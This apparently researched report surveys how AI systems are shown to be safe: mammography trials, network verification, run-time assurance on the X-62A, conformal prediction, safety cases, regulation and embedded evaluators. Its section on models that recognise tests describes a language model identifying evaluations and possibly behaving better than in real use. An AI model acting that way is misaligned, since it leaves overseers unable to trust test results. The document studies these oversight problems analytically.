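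The manufacturer later changed the system to use a cheaper handheld camera that captures less of the retina, and had it tested again instead of relying on the old result. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new study, which took place at eight doctors' surgeries in 2023, with the outcomes and statistical tests registered in advance. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three trials of another company's system with more than 1,200 patients, though several of the researchers work for that company.

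### The MASAI trial of breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could reduce that work without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either the usual double reading or reading with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

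Random assignment avoids the problem that weakened the Polish colonoscopy study, in which patients or workloads may have changed when AI was introduced. With about 53,000 women in each, the two groups should be alike in nearly everything except the reading method, including factors nobody recorded.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an early safety check on the first 80,033 women in the trial, which found no sign that AI reduced detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in the full trial, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 with double reading. They also had 44 per cent less reading to do.

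Finding more cancers doesn't show how many the screening missed. For that, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the result in January 2026:

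| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial had a non-inferiority design, meaning it set out to show that AI was no more than 20 per cent worse, not that it was better. The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that interval is just under the limit of 1.20, so AI passed. The interval also includes 1, so the drop from 93 to 82 interval cancers could easily be chance. The subtitle of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", therefore overstates the result. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of aggressive types (43 against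 59), but the researchers present this difference as a description, not as the result of a statistical test.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant but also needs careful interpretation. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have become apparent within two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early is the purpose of screening. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Later screening rounds and longer follow-up could show how many there were of each.

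### Testing the radiologist and the software together

MASAI tested a combination of software, reading rules and people, and the software's accuracy is only one part of that combination. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial did not test whether the software can read mammograms alone.

Suppose 100 women have cancer. The software marks 80 of the cancers, a radiologist alone would find 75, and their errors are unrelated. On average, both would catch 60, only the software 20, only the radiologist 15, and neither 5. The software's marks stay the same, but the number of cancers the pair finds depends on how she responds to them. If she accepts every correct mark and keeps searching as carefully as before, the pair finds 95. If she dismisses half the marks on cancers she hadn't noticed, it finds 85. If she also searches less carefully where there is no mark, and so misses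 10 of the 15 that only she would have caught, it finds 75, as many as she would find alone.

Studies that use old images can't measure how radiologists react to AI. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* ran a commercial system on more than 250,000 Danish mammograms and calculated what would have happened if it had replaced the first of the two readers. This is an inexpensive way to test the software on a whole population. But the radiologists had made their decisions years earlier, without AI, so the calculation assumes they would have decided the same way with it.

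Trials also test different arrangements of radiologists and AI, so their results measure different things. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, a radiologist paired with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and AI alone found 0.98 times as many. In a Korean study where one radiologist normally reads each image, AI support raised detection by 13.8 per cent. The review calculates an average across these two studies and MASAI but advises against using it.

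A hospital that wants to rely on MASAI should therefore copy the trial's arrangement as well as buy the software. It should also consider the software version, since MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, version 1.7 gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5 per cent. Because mammograms with the top score go to two radiologists, the newer version would probably send more of these women's mammograms to a second reader. MASAI did not test this apparent improvement. Radiologists may also search differently after years of working with the software's marks.

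### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a mammography program, a language model may be able to behave differently in a trial than in ordinary use. A test of whether a model will misuse a password or help with a crime usually involves an invented company, an easy opportunity to misbehave and unusually tidy files, and a model trained on vast amounts of text can detect such signs. If it then behaves better than it would in real use, the test results will be misleading no matter how many cases the testers run.

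*Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The previous model's figures were 72 and 11 per cent. Testers who look only for open remarks about being tested would miss most cases in which the model identifies a test.

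Suppose a model passes 3,000 safety tests, but recognises 80 per cent of them as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 600 are evidence of how it behaves in use, so the 3/n rule puts the upper limit on its failure rate in use at 0.5 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

This is a worst case, which assumes that the model can tell a test from real work and behaves differently when it does. A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour. A model might also suspect a test just as often during real work, in which case its caution would carry over.

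Testers can partly measure how much a model's behaviour depends on recognizing a test. They can run the same task with and without the signs that give a test away, or build tests from records of real work. If the model behaves worse as the tests become more realistic, its scores on the less realistic tests were too high. If its behaviour stays the same, that is reassuring only up to the level of realism tested. The most direct check is to compare test results with the model's behaviour among real users, but records of that behaviour don't exist until after deployment.

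## Mathematical proof and limits enforced during operation

Developers can also seek guarantees that cover cases not tested in trials, without knowing why a network decides as it does. They can prove that no input in a given range leads to a forbidden output, or add a simple controller that takes over near a safety limit. They can also have the system output a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

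### Proving that a network never gives a forbidden output

The ACAS Xu system advises uncrewed aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its designers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they tried replacing it with 45 small neural networks that fit into three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The network then scores five options, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score: "clear of conflict" (no need to turn), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

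Simulating 1.5 million encounters had been part of earlier certification methods, but the inputs vary continuously, so there are always untested cases between the tested ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved properties that cover every case in a range. One of them concerns another aircraft coming head-on, and applies whenever

- the distance is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
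- the other aircraft is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead
- the two headings differ by at least 3.10 radians, so the aircraft are flying almost directly towards each other
- the speeds are at least 980 and 960 feet a second.

In all these cases, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". The verifier searches the range for an input that breaks this rule. If it shows that there is none, the rule is proved for the whole range.

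Each unit in these networks turns a negative total into zero, so it is either off or on. Once the verifier fixes which units are on, the network reduces to linear equations, and a standard method can determine whether they allow a violation. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, about 10⁹⁰, so the verifier has to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

For example, suppose a tiny network has one input, x, between −1 and 1, and two units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Its output is their sum, which must not exceed 1.5. Each unit can reach 1, so a rough upper limit on the output is 2, which is too high to prove that the network meets the requirement. The verifier then considers two cases. If x is zero or more, the second unit outputs 0 and the network outputs x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the network outputs −x, which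 is also at most 1. This proves that the output never exceeds 1.5, without running the network on any input.

On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others. They proved the head-on property for all 42 networks it applied to, in just under eight hours of computing. Other properties turned out differently:

| Property | Networks | Result |
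|---|---|---|
| Other aircraft distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Large vertical separation: never advise a strong turn | 1 | No answer in the time allowed |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": advise "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The last failure was a real fault, which the developers planned to fix by retraining the network. A proof's usefulness depends on the property it checks, and the property behind the 35 failures in the first row was too strict. It counted the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice as a failure, but the researchers later decided that this tendency was acceptable.

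The proof of the head-on property is also limited, because it rules out absurd advice in that situation but doesn't show that following the advice prevents a collision. At those speeds the aircraft are less than a second apart, and even a strong turn of 3 degrees a second would move one of them only about 20 feet sideways in that time. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with a separate analysis of the aircraft's motion to show that the advice prevents collisions.

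### What verifiers could handle in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) compared 13 verification tools. Three of them settled all 186 questions about ACAS Xu within a limit of just under two minutes each. In 2017, Katz and colleagues spent more than four days of computing on a single property.

The largest network in the competition was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties set for this network, some of which allowed changes to every pixel. It proved only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers, which had fewer than 80,000 parameters and use the same basic design as language models, though this set left out the easiest properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but it gave ten wrong answers on other networks. The set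 also left out properties with known counterexamples, so it would rarely expose a tool that reports false proofs.

A verifier is software and can have bugs. The winner gave one wrong answer in the main part of the competition, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, gave none. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change a result very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

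Even a perfect verifier would need a precise property to check, and nobody can write one for "recognises a pedestrian". An engineer can specify a range such as "between 1,500 and 1,800 feet", but not which combinations of pixel values show a pedestrian. Researchers therefore usually take one photograph with a known label and prove that small changes to its pixels don't change the network's answer. Such a proof doesn't cover pedestrians in other clothes, in other poses or behind a parked car.

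The permitted changes can be tiny. One set of 100 properties allowed the camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of them. On networks that recognise traffic signs, it found pixel changes within the permitted range that broke 36 of 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the properties.

Researchers can cover more realistic changes by having a second network generate the images. One set of properties in the competition uses this method for pictures of a vehicle at different distances. The proof covers every image the generator can produce from the permitted inputs, but somebody still has to show that those images resemble what a real camera would record.

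### Taking over before a limit is crossed

Run-time assurance doesn't require a proof about the network, because it assumes that the network may do anything. It has three parts:

1. A monitor reads the aircraft's position and speed many times a second and predicts what would happen if a backup controller took over now.
2. A switching rule leaves the network in charge as long as the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits.
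3. The backup controller performs a simple manoeuvre, such as levelling the wings and pulling up, that engineers can analyse fully.

Suppose an aircraft must stay above 1,500 metres and is descending at 100 metres a second. The backup can reduce the descent rate by 20 metres a second every second, so it needs five seconds and 250 metres to level off. If it took over at 1,800 metres, the aircraft's lowest point would be 1,550 metres, 50 metres above the limit. Taking over at 1,750 metres would leave no margin. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the aircraft drops 10 metres between checks, so the backup has to take over slightly above 1,750 metres, with an extra allowance for sensor and prediction errors.

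The backup manoeuvre must also end in a state the aircraft can safely maintain. Unlike a car, which can often stop, an aircraft has to keep flying, so the manoeuvre might end in level flight above the minimum height.

The F-16's Auto-GCAS is a safeguard of this kind already in service, although it watches a human pilot. It takes over completely, which can spoil a manoeuvre. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler system called Guardrails, which sends the aircraft a mixture of two commands:

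(1 − λ) × the pilot's or AI's command + λ × the backup's command

Far from any limit, λ is 0 and the system changes nothing. As the margin shrinks, λ rises towards 1, where the backup has full control. The researchers tested Guardrails in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on height, g-forces and where the aircraft could go. A human pilot deliberately tried to break these limits, and the system kept the aircraft within all of them. These flights didn't test the system with an AI agent in control, although the method doesn't depend on who gives the commands.

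The guarantee covers only the limits engineers wrote down, and it holds only if the sensors, the model of the aircraft and the backup all work. A monitor can keep an AI agent above 1,500 metres, but it can stop the agent from attacking a friendly aircraft only if it has an independent way to tell friend from enemy, which the Patriot crews in Iraq lacked.

### Dogfights with the X-62A

The aircraft in the Guardrails tests was the X-62A, or VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight-control software. Machine learning agents also flew their first real dogfights in this aircraft, as part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to "increase trust in combat autonomy". *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) describes ACE's first contest in 2020, in which agents from eight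 companies fought each other in simulation and the winner then beat an expert human pilot.

Developers put agents on the X-62A in December 2022, at first against simulated opponents. In September 2023 an agent fought a crewed F-16. According to DARPA's 2024 account, the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to head-on passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour.

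The agents learned in a simulator before they flew, and developers used data from the flights to improve the simulation. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes similar preparation in more detail, for a planned test in which a neural network would fly in formation. The planners would simulate every scenario first, set a minimum and maximum altitude, include no opponent and keep a safety pilot ready to take control. A dogfight can't follow such a tight plan, because the other pilot is trying to be unpredictable.

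In the air, the X-62A's safety system could disconnect an agent that exceeded set limits, and the safety pilots aboard could switch the agent off. DARPA reported that the pilots never needed to do so during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights, which would have weakened any safety record based on counting flights. Limits enforced from outside the agent have an advantage because they can stay the same when the agent changes.

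Researchers learned less from the flights about whether pilots' trust was well calibrated. A safety pilot who leaves an agent switched on is relying on it, but she may be watching it closely because she distrusts it. Earlier in the programme, researchers recorded pilots' physical responses in a training jet while a pilot in the front seat carried out an AI's commands by hand. These responses are only indirect evidence of trust.

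The best-known statement of trust came from Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, who rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while AI flew it in pursuit of a crewed jet. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reports that after the flight he was willing to trust the AI to decide whether to launch weapons. But he had only watched it fly and had not seen it choose targets, so his trust lacked what Lee and See call specificity. The three-year study of Auto-GCAS pilots is much better evidence about how trust develops.

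By 2026, the tests had moved from dogfights to intercepts. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents flew 27 intercepts over eight flights, using an infrared sensor to find their targets. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) identifies the target as a T-38 training jet. As before, the aircraft followed the AI's commands only within limits that its users had set, according to *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026). Even if all 27 intercepts succeeded, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 11 per cent under the 3/n rule.

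Only one X-62A exists, which limits how much testing it can do. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as too slow and expensive for an Air Force that plans to buy more than a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft. The Air Force and DARPA have therefore modified several ordinary F-16s under a programme called VENOM. In July 2026, DARPA announced that an AI agent was flying one of them in tests, with a person supervising (DARPA, 2026).

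### Sets of answers that contain the truth at a chosen rate

Conformal prediction works for tasks where a dangerous output is hard to define but someone can check the right answer afterwards. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes it as giving error bounds with no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data.

Suppose a hospital has an opaque model that gives a probability to each possible diagnosis, and is willing to accept a 10 per cent error rate. It takes 99 past cases that the model wasn't trained on and whose diagnoses it knows. For each case it calculates a score:

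1 − the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis

A high score means the model did badly. The hospital sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its cut-off. For a new patient, it lists every diagnosis that would score at or below the cut-off.

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new case is the same sort of case as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all 100 scores are in order. It has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest, and in that case the list includes the correct diagnosis. In general, with n past cases and an error allowance of α, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where

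k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

If the cut-off is 0.8, the list includes every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 20 per cent. The list for a patient with probabilities of 90, 6 and 4 per cent contains one diagnosis, while the list for a patient with 45, 35 and 20 per cent contains all three. A bad model can still meet the guarantee, but its lists will be long, and a list containing both "healthy" and "cancer" may be correct without helping the doctor much.

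The 90 per cent is an average over cases. If 900 of 1,000 patients have common diseases and the lists are right for 95 per cent of them, the lists could be right for only 45 per cent of the other 100 and still be right for 90 per cent overall. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee the rate for every kind of case without further assumptions about the data. A hospital can calibrate separately for groups it chooses in advance, if it has enough past cases from each.

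The 90 per cent is also an average over possible sets of past cases. With only 99 past cases, the true rate for one hospital's cut-off will typically be about three percentage points above or below 90.

Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because new cases no longer come from the same distribution as the old ones. If a new scanner makes the model less accurate, scores rise, and more than 10 per cent of them will exceed the old cut-off. Statisticians can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, but they need to know how the cases have changed.

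Guaranteeing that errors are very rare is as difficult here as it is in testing. To guarantee an error rate of one in a billion and still produce a useful list, the hospital would need about a billion past cases.

### Why language models are harder

A proof about a language model needs a defined set of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words or parts of words, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of length 20. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model might have to try every one, so practical proofs need a set of inputs with more structure. Looking inside the model has helped only a little so far. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on how GPT-2, a small model from 2019, distributes its attention between words, but only in its first two layers and for inputs close to particular examples. *The Misery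 of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete, meaning they may fail to prove something true.

Proving properties of a small filter attached to a language model is more practical. The 2026 competition included filters meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is human, or asks it for medical advice. A language model turns each sentence into numbers, and a network with one hidden layer classifies them. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 properties, but 662 of them were false. Some of the counterexamples may be combinations of numbers that no real sentence would produce. The proofs also don't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers, so a question worded unexpectedly could still get past the filter.

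Run-time assurance needs a limit that a simple monitor can check, but no sensor can measure whether a paragraph of medical advice is dangerous. A second language model could judge it, but that monitor would be opaque too. Refusing to answer is also a flawed backup, because it is not always safe for someone asking about an overdose. The method is better suited to AI agents that act through other software. A few lines of code can block any payment above £500, whatever the agent's reasons, but the developer must also plan for an agent that makes ten payments of £400.

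Conformal prediction works well when a language model chooses from a fixed list of options. Open questions have no such list, and a correct answer can be worded in thousands of ways. Developers can have the model write several answers and calibrate how many are needed to include an acceptable one, but somebody has to judge which answers are acceptable in the calibration cases. Those cases must also resemble future questions, but users keep changing what they ask. People who discover a weakness may ask about it more often, and an attacker will look for questions the model gets wrong.

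## How regulators and developers combine the evidence

A regulator deciding whether to approve an AI system may get trial results, audits and proofs, none of which covers everything that could go wrong. One way to combine them is in a structured argument called a safety case. Several dangerous industries already use safety cases, and Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988.

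### A safety case for reading mammograms

A safety case starts with a claim narrow enough to check. "This software reads mammograms safely" is too broad, because it covers every scanner, patient and way of working. A hospital could instead claim that screening with one version of the software misses no more cancers than double reading, for women aged 50 to 70, on the hospital's two types of scanner, with at least one radiologist reading every examination. Those conditions are the operating domain. The hospital then divides the claim into sub-claims, and gives the evidence and the remaining doubts for each:

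| Sub-claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The software works on this hospital's images | An audit of past mammograms, split by scanner, age and ethnicity | Some groups are small, and the records omit cancers that nobody found |
| Radiologists using it miss no more cancers than before | A randomised trial with the same reading arrangement, such as MASAI | The trial took place elsewhere, with an older version |
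| Radiologists still catch the software's mistakes | User training, then regular test cases with planted errors | Radiologists may be more careful if they suspect a test |
| The hospital would notice a decline and could act on it | Monthly checks of risk scores and recall rates, and a plan for returning to double reading | Missed cancers can take two years to appear |

The hospital can deal with a doubt by collecting more evidence or by narrowing the claim. For instance, if the audit includes very few women with breast implants, the hospital could exclude these women from the claim and have two radiologists read their mammograms. Otherwise the doubt stays in the document, and a named person has to accept the risk.

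Small doubts about the sub-claims add up to a larger doubt about the main claim. If the main claim needs all four sub-claims and an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each, she should be only about 81 per cent sure of the main claim (0.95⁴), assuming the doubts are unrelated.

Monitoring is also limited because a single hospital sees too few interval cancers to detect a modest decline quickly. At MASAI's rate for double reading, 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, a hospital that screens 20,000 women a year would expect about 35 from each year's screening. If the software raised that rate by 20 per cent, the hospital would expect 42, but chance alone typically moves a count of 35 by about six. The hospital would need several years of data, or data from other hospitals, to be confident that the rate had changed. It could notice a sudden jump in the software's risk scores within days, so the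 table includes both measures.

### What four sets of rules require

Approval rules differ in how closely they follow this pattern. None of the four below requires anyone to trace how a network's weights produce its output, so evidence of performance can be enough to approve an opaque system. But all four require people to understand something about the system.

| Setting | Main evidence | What people must understand |
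|---|---|---|
| European aviation | How developers chose the data and trained the model, and tests across the operating domain | Engineers and pilots need explanations that suit their tasks |
| US medical devices | Performance on patient data, often with clinicians using the device | Users need to know the intended use and known limits |
| EU AI Act | Risk management, data checks, documentation, and tests of accuracy and robustness | Overseers must understand the system's limits and be able to interpret its output |
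| US autonomous weapons | Realistic tests, legal review and, for most systems, senior approval | Operators need controls and displays that they can readily understand |

### Aviation

Developers of critical aircraft software normally have to trace each requirement to the code that meets it, but they can't trace requirements to a neural network's weights in the same way. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called learning assurance. Under the second issue of its machine learning guidance, from March 2024, developers define the operating domain, show that their data cover it, keep training and test data separate, and check that the network behaves the same way when it runs on the aircraft's hardware. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team, but not more advanced automation.

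EASA accepts that developers may be unable to open the black box far enough, in which case they have to reduce the remaining risk another way, such as with run-time assurance. EASA also distinguishes the explanations that engineers and accident investigators need from those a pilot needs in flight. A pilot needs to know when the system has left its operating domain, but doesn't need neuron-level detail.

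The guidance isn't binding. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI. ED-324/ARP6983, the industry standard that the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are writing together, was still a draft then. The EU's AI Act applies to aircraft mostly through the EU's civil aviation law, which the EU amended in July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

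Learning assurance can't make it practical to demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. A network is therefore much easier to justify where a failure would be only a nuisance, or where a simpler component can catch it.

### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges devices mainly by how they perform. The maker of a new kind of device has to provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective, but for a more familiar kind, the maker can often show instead that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For software that finds and assesses suspicious areas on mammograms, the rules require makers to test the software alone and to test whether it improves radiologists' performance. Makers can run these tests on old images in a laboratory, so they don't need a trial as large as MASAI.

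Under a 2016 law, some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a medical device, and so doesn't need FDA review, if the doctors can independently examine the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption.

A significant change to an approved medical device normally needs a new application, which is awkward for makers who want to keep retraining their software. In 2022 Congress allowed makers to agree changes with the FDA in advance through a predetermined change control plan, and the FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. A plan describes the changes, how the maker will test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, a maker might plan to retrain its mammogram software for a new scanner, and to release the new version only if it finds at least 85 per cent of the cancers in a set of test images. If the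 version passes, the maker can release it without another application. The maker can't use the plan to start selling the software for a different disease.

Passing a test is weaker evidence that software is good enough if the maker can keep trying new versions. Suppose a version that isn't good enough has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the maker tests ten such versions, each on fresh images, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A good plan would limit the number of attempts or raise the pass mark to allow for them. Testing only the new software would also miss any change in how radiologists respond to it.

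### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and AI used in hiring, credit and policing. Developers must manage risks throughout the system's life, check their data for bias, and keep technical documentation. The system must be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and transparent enough for users to interpret its output.

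Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much (which the article calls automation bias), and override or stop it. The trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan suggested that awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Developers could get better evidence by planting errors and counting how many the overseers catch, but Article 14 doesn't specifically require this.

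These high-risk duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that delayed them entered into force six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products. The National Law Review includes medical devices in the second group. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only gives the EU more time.

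The Act also allows a form of pre-agreed update. A substantial change normally requires a new assessment, unless the developer planned the change and included it in the original assessment.

### Autonomous weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. In the United States, the main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person doesn't have to approve each attack.

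Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it, and test it again if machine learning changes how it operates. If the weapon cannot keep its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, it must stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need.

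The directive leaves out much of what went wrong in the military incidents described earlier. Human-supervised systems that defend a base against sudden attacks, such as Patriot, don't need the senior review. The directive also applies only to weapons, not to software that advises people. Maven can recommend a target, or a chatbot can help write a false intelligence report, without counting as an autonomous weapon.

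In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, issued an AI strategy whose goal is to make the newest commercial models available to the military within 30 days of public release. Thirty days is enough time to rerun automated tests, but far too little to learn how operators' reliance on a new model develops.

### Models without a fixed operating domain

Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, so its developer can't limit a claim to an operating domain as a hospital can. The developer can instead argue that a particular kind of harm is unlikely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The report's eight main claims include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that unnoticed severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The report also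 lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In October they agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

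The argument that an AI system is safe because its capabilities are limited works only until the models improve. A fighter agent that has never left the simulator can't crash a real aircraft, but that isn't evidence that it can fly one safely.

The report's claim about unnoticed misalignment shows why the evidence is hard to combine. Anthropic supports it with four sub-claims, about earlier models, adversarially designed training, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour. Two of these conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is misaligned, and each of the four findings is three times as likely if it is not. The chance falls to about 0.1 per cent if the findings are independent, but only to about 3.6 per cent if they all share a flaw that makes them count as one finding. A model that recognises when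 it is being tested could create such a flaw. METR (2026) had already raised this problem in March, in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

Developers can also set a threshold at which they will take more precautions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concerns the danger that AI could automate research and development. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The disagreement matters because an early warning is useful only if the company recognises it while the risk is still low.

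### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that this isn't enough, because a model can do serious harm while only the company's own staff are using it, and because the risk depends on the company's monitoring and controls as well as on the model. METR had already assessed these risks in a pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

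In September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies called for evaluators to work inside the companies. More than 100 people then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for these evaluators to have editorial control, protection from retaliation, the same access as the company's senior risk staff, and no payment that depends on their findings.

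Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work with company equipment and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

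Redactions can still remove most of the argument for a published conclusion. METR could publish its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but can't check whether it supports the conclusions.

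OpenAI reached agreements with four organisations in November, on narrower terms. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own safeguards or their successors', as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire is analysing models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

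The fourth organisation, Transluce, has published its detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, its staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a few models and their raw reasoning. OpenAI has to approve the staff and decides whether they get further access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap because internal use is one of the main reasons for having embedded assessors. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted report, and Transluce can tell the public if the restrictions affected its conclusions.

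Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. He also quotes Apollo's account of an unusual restriction, under which Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

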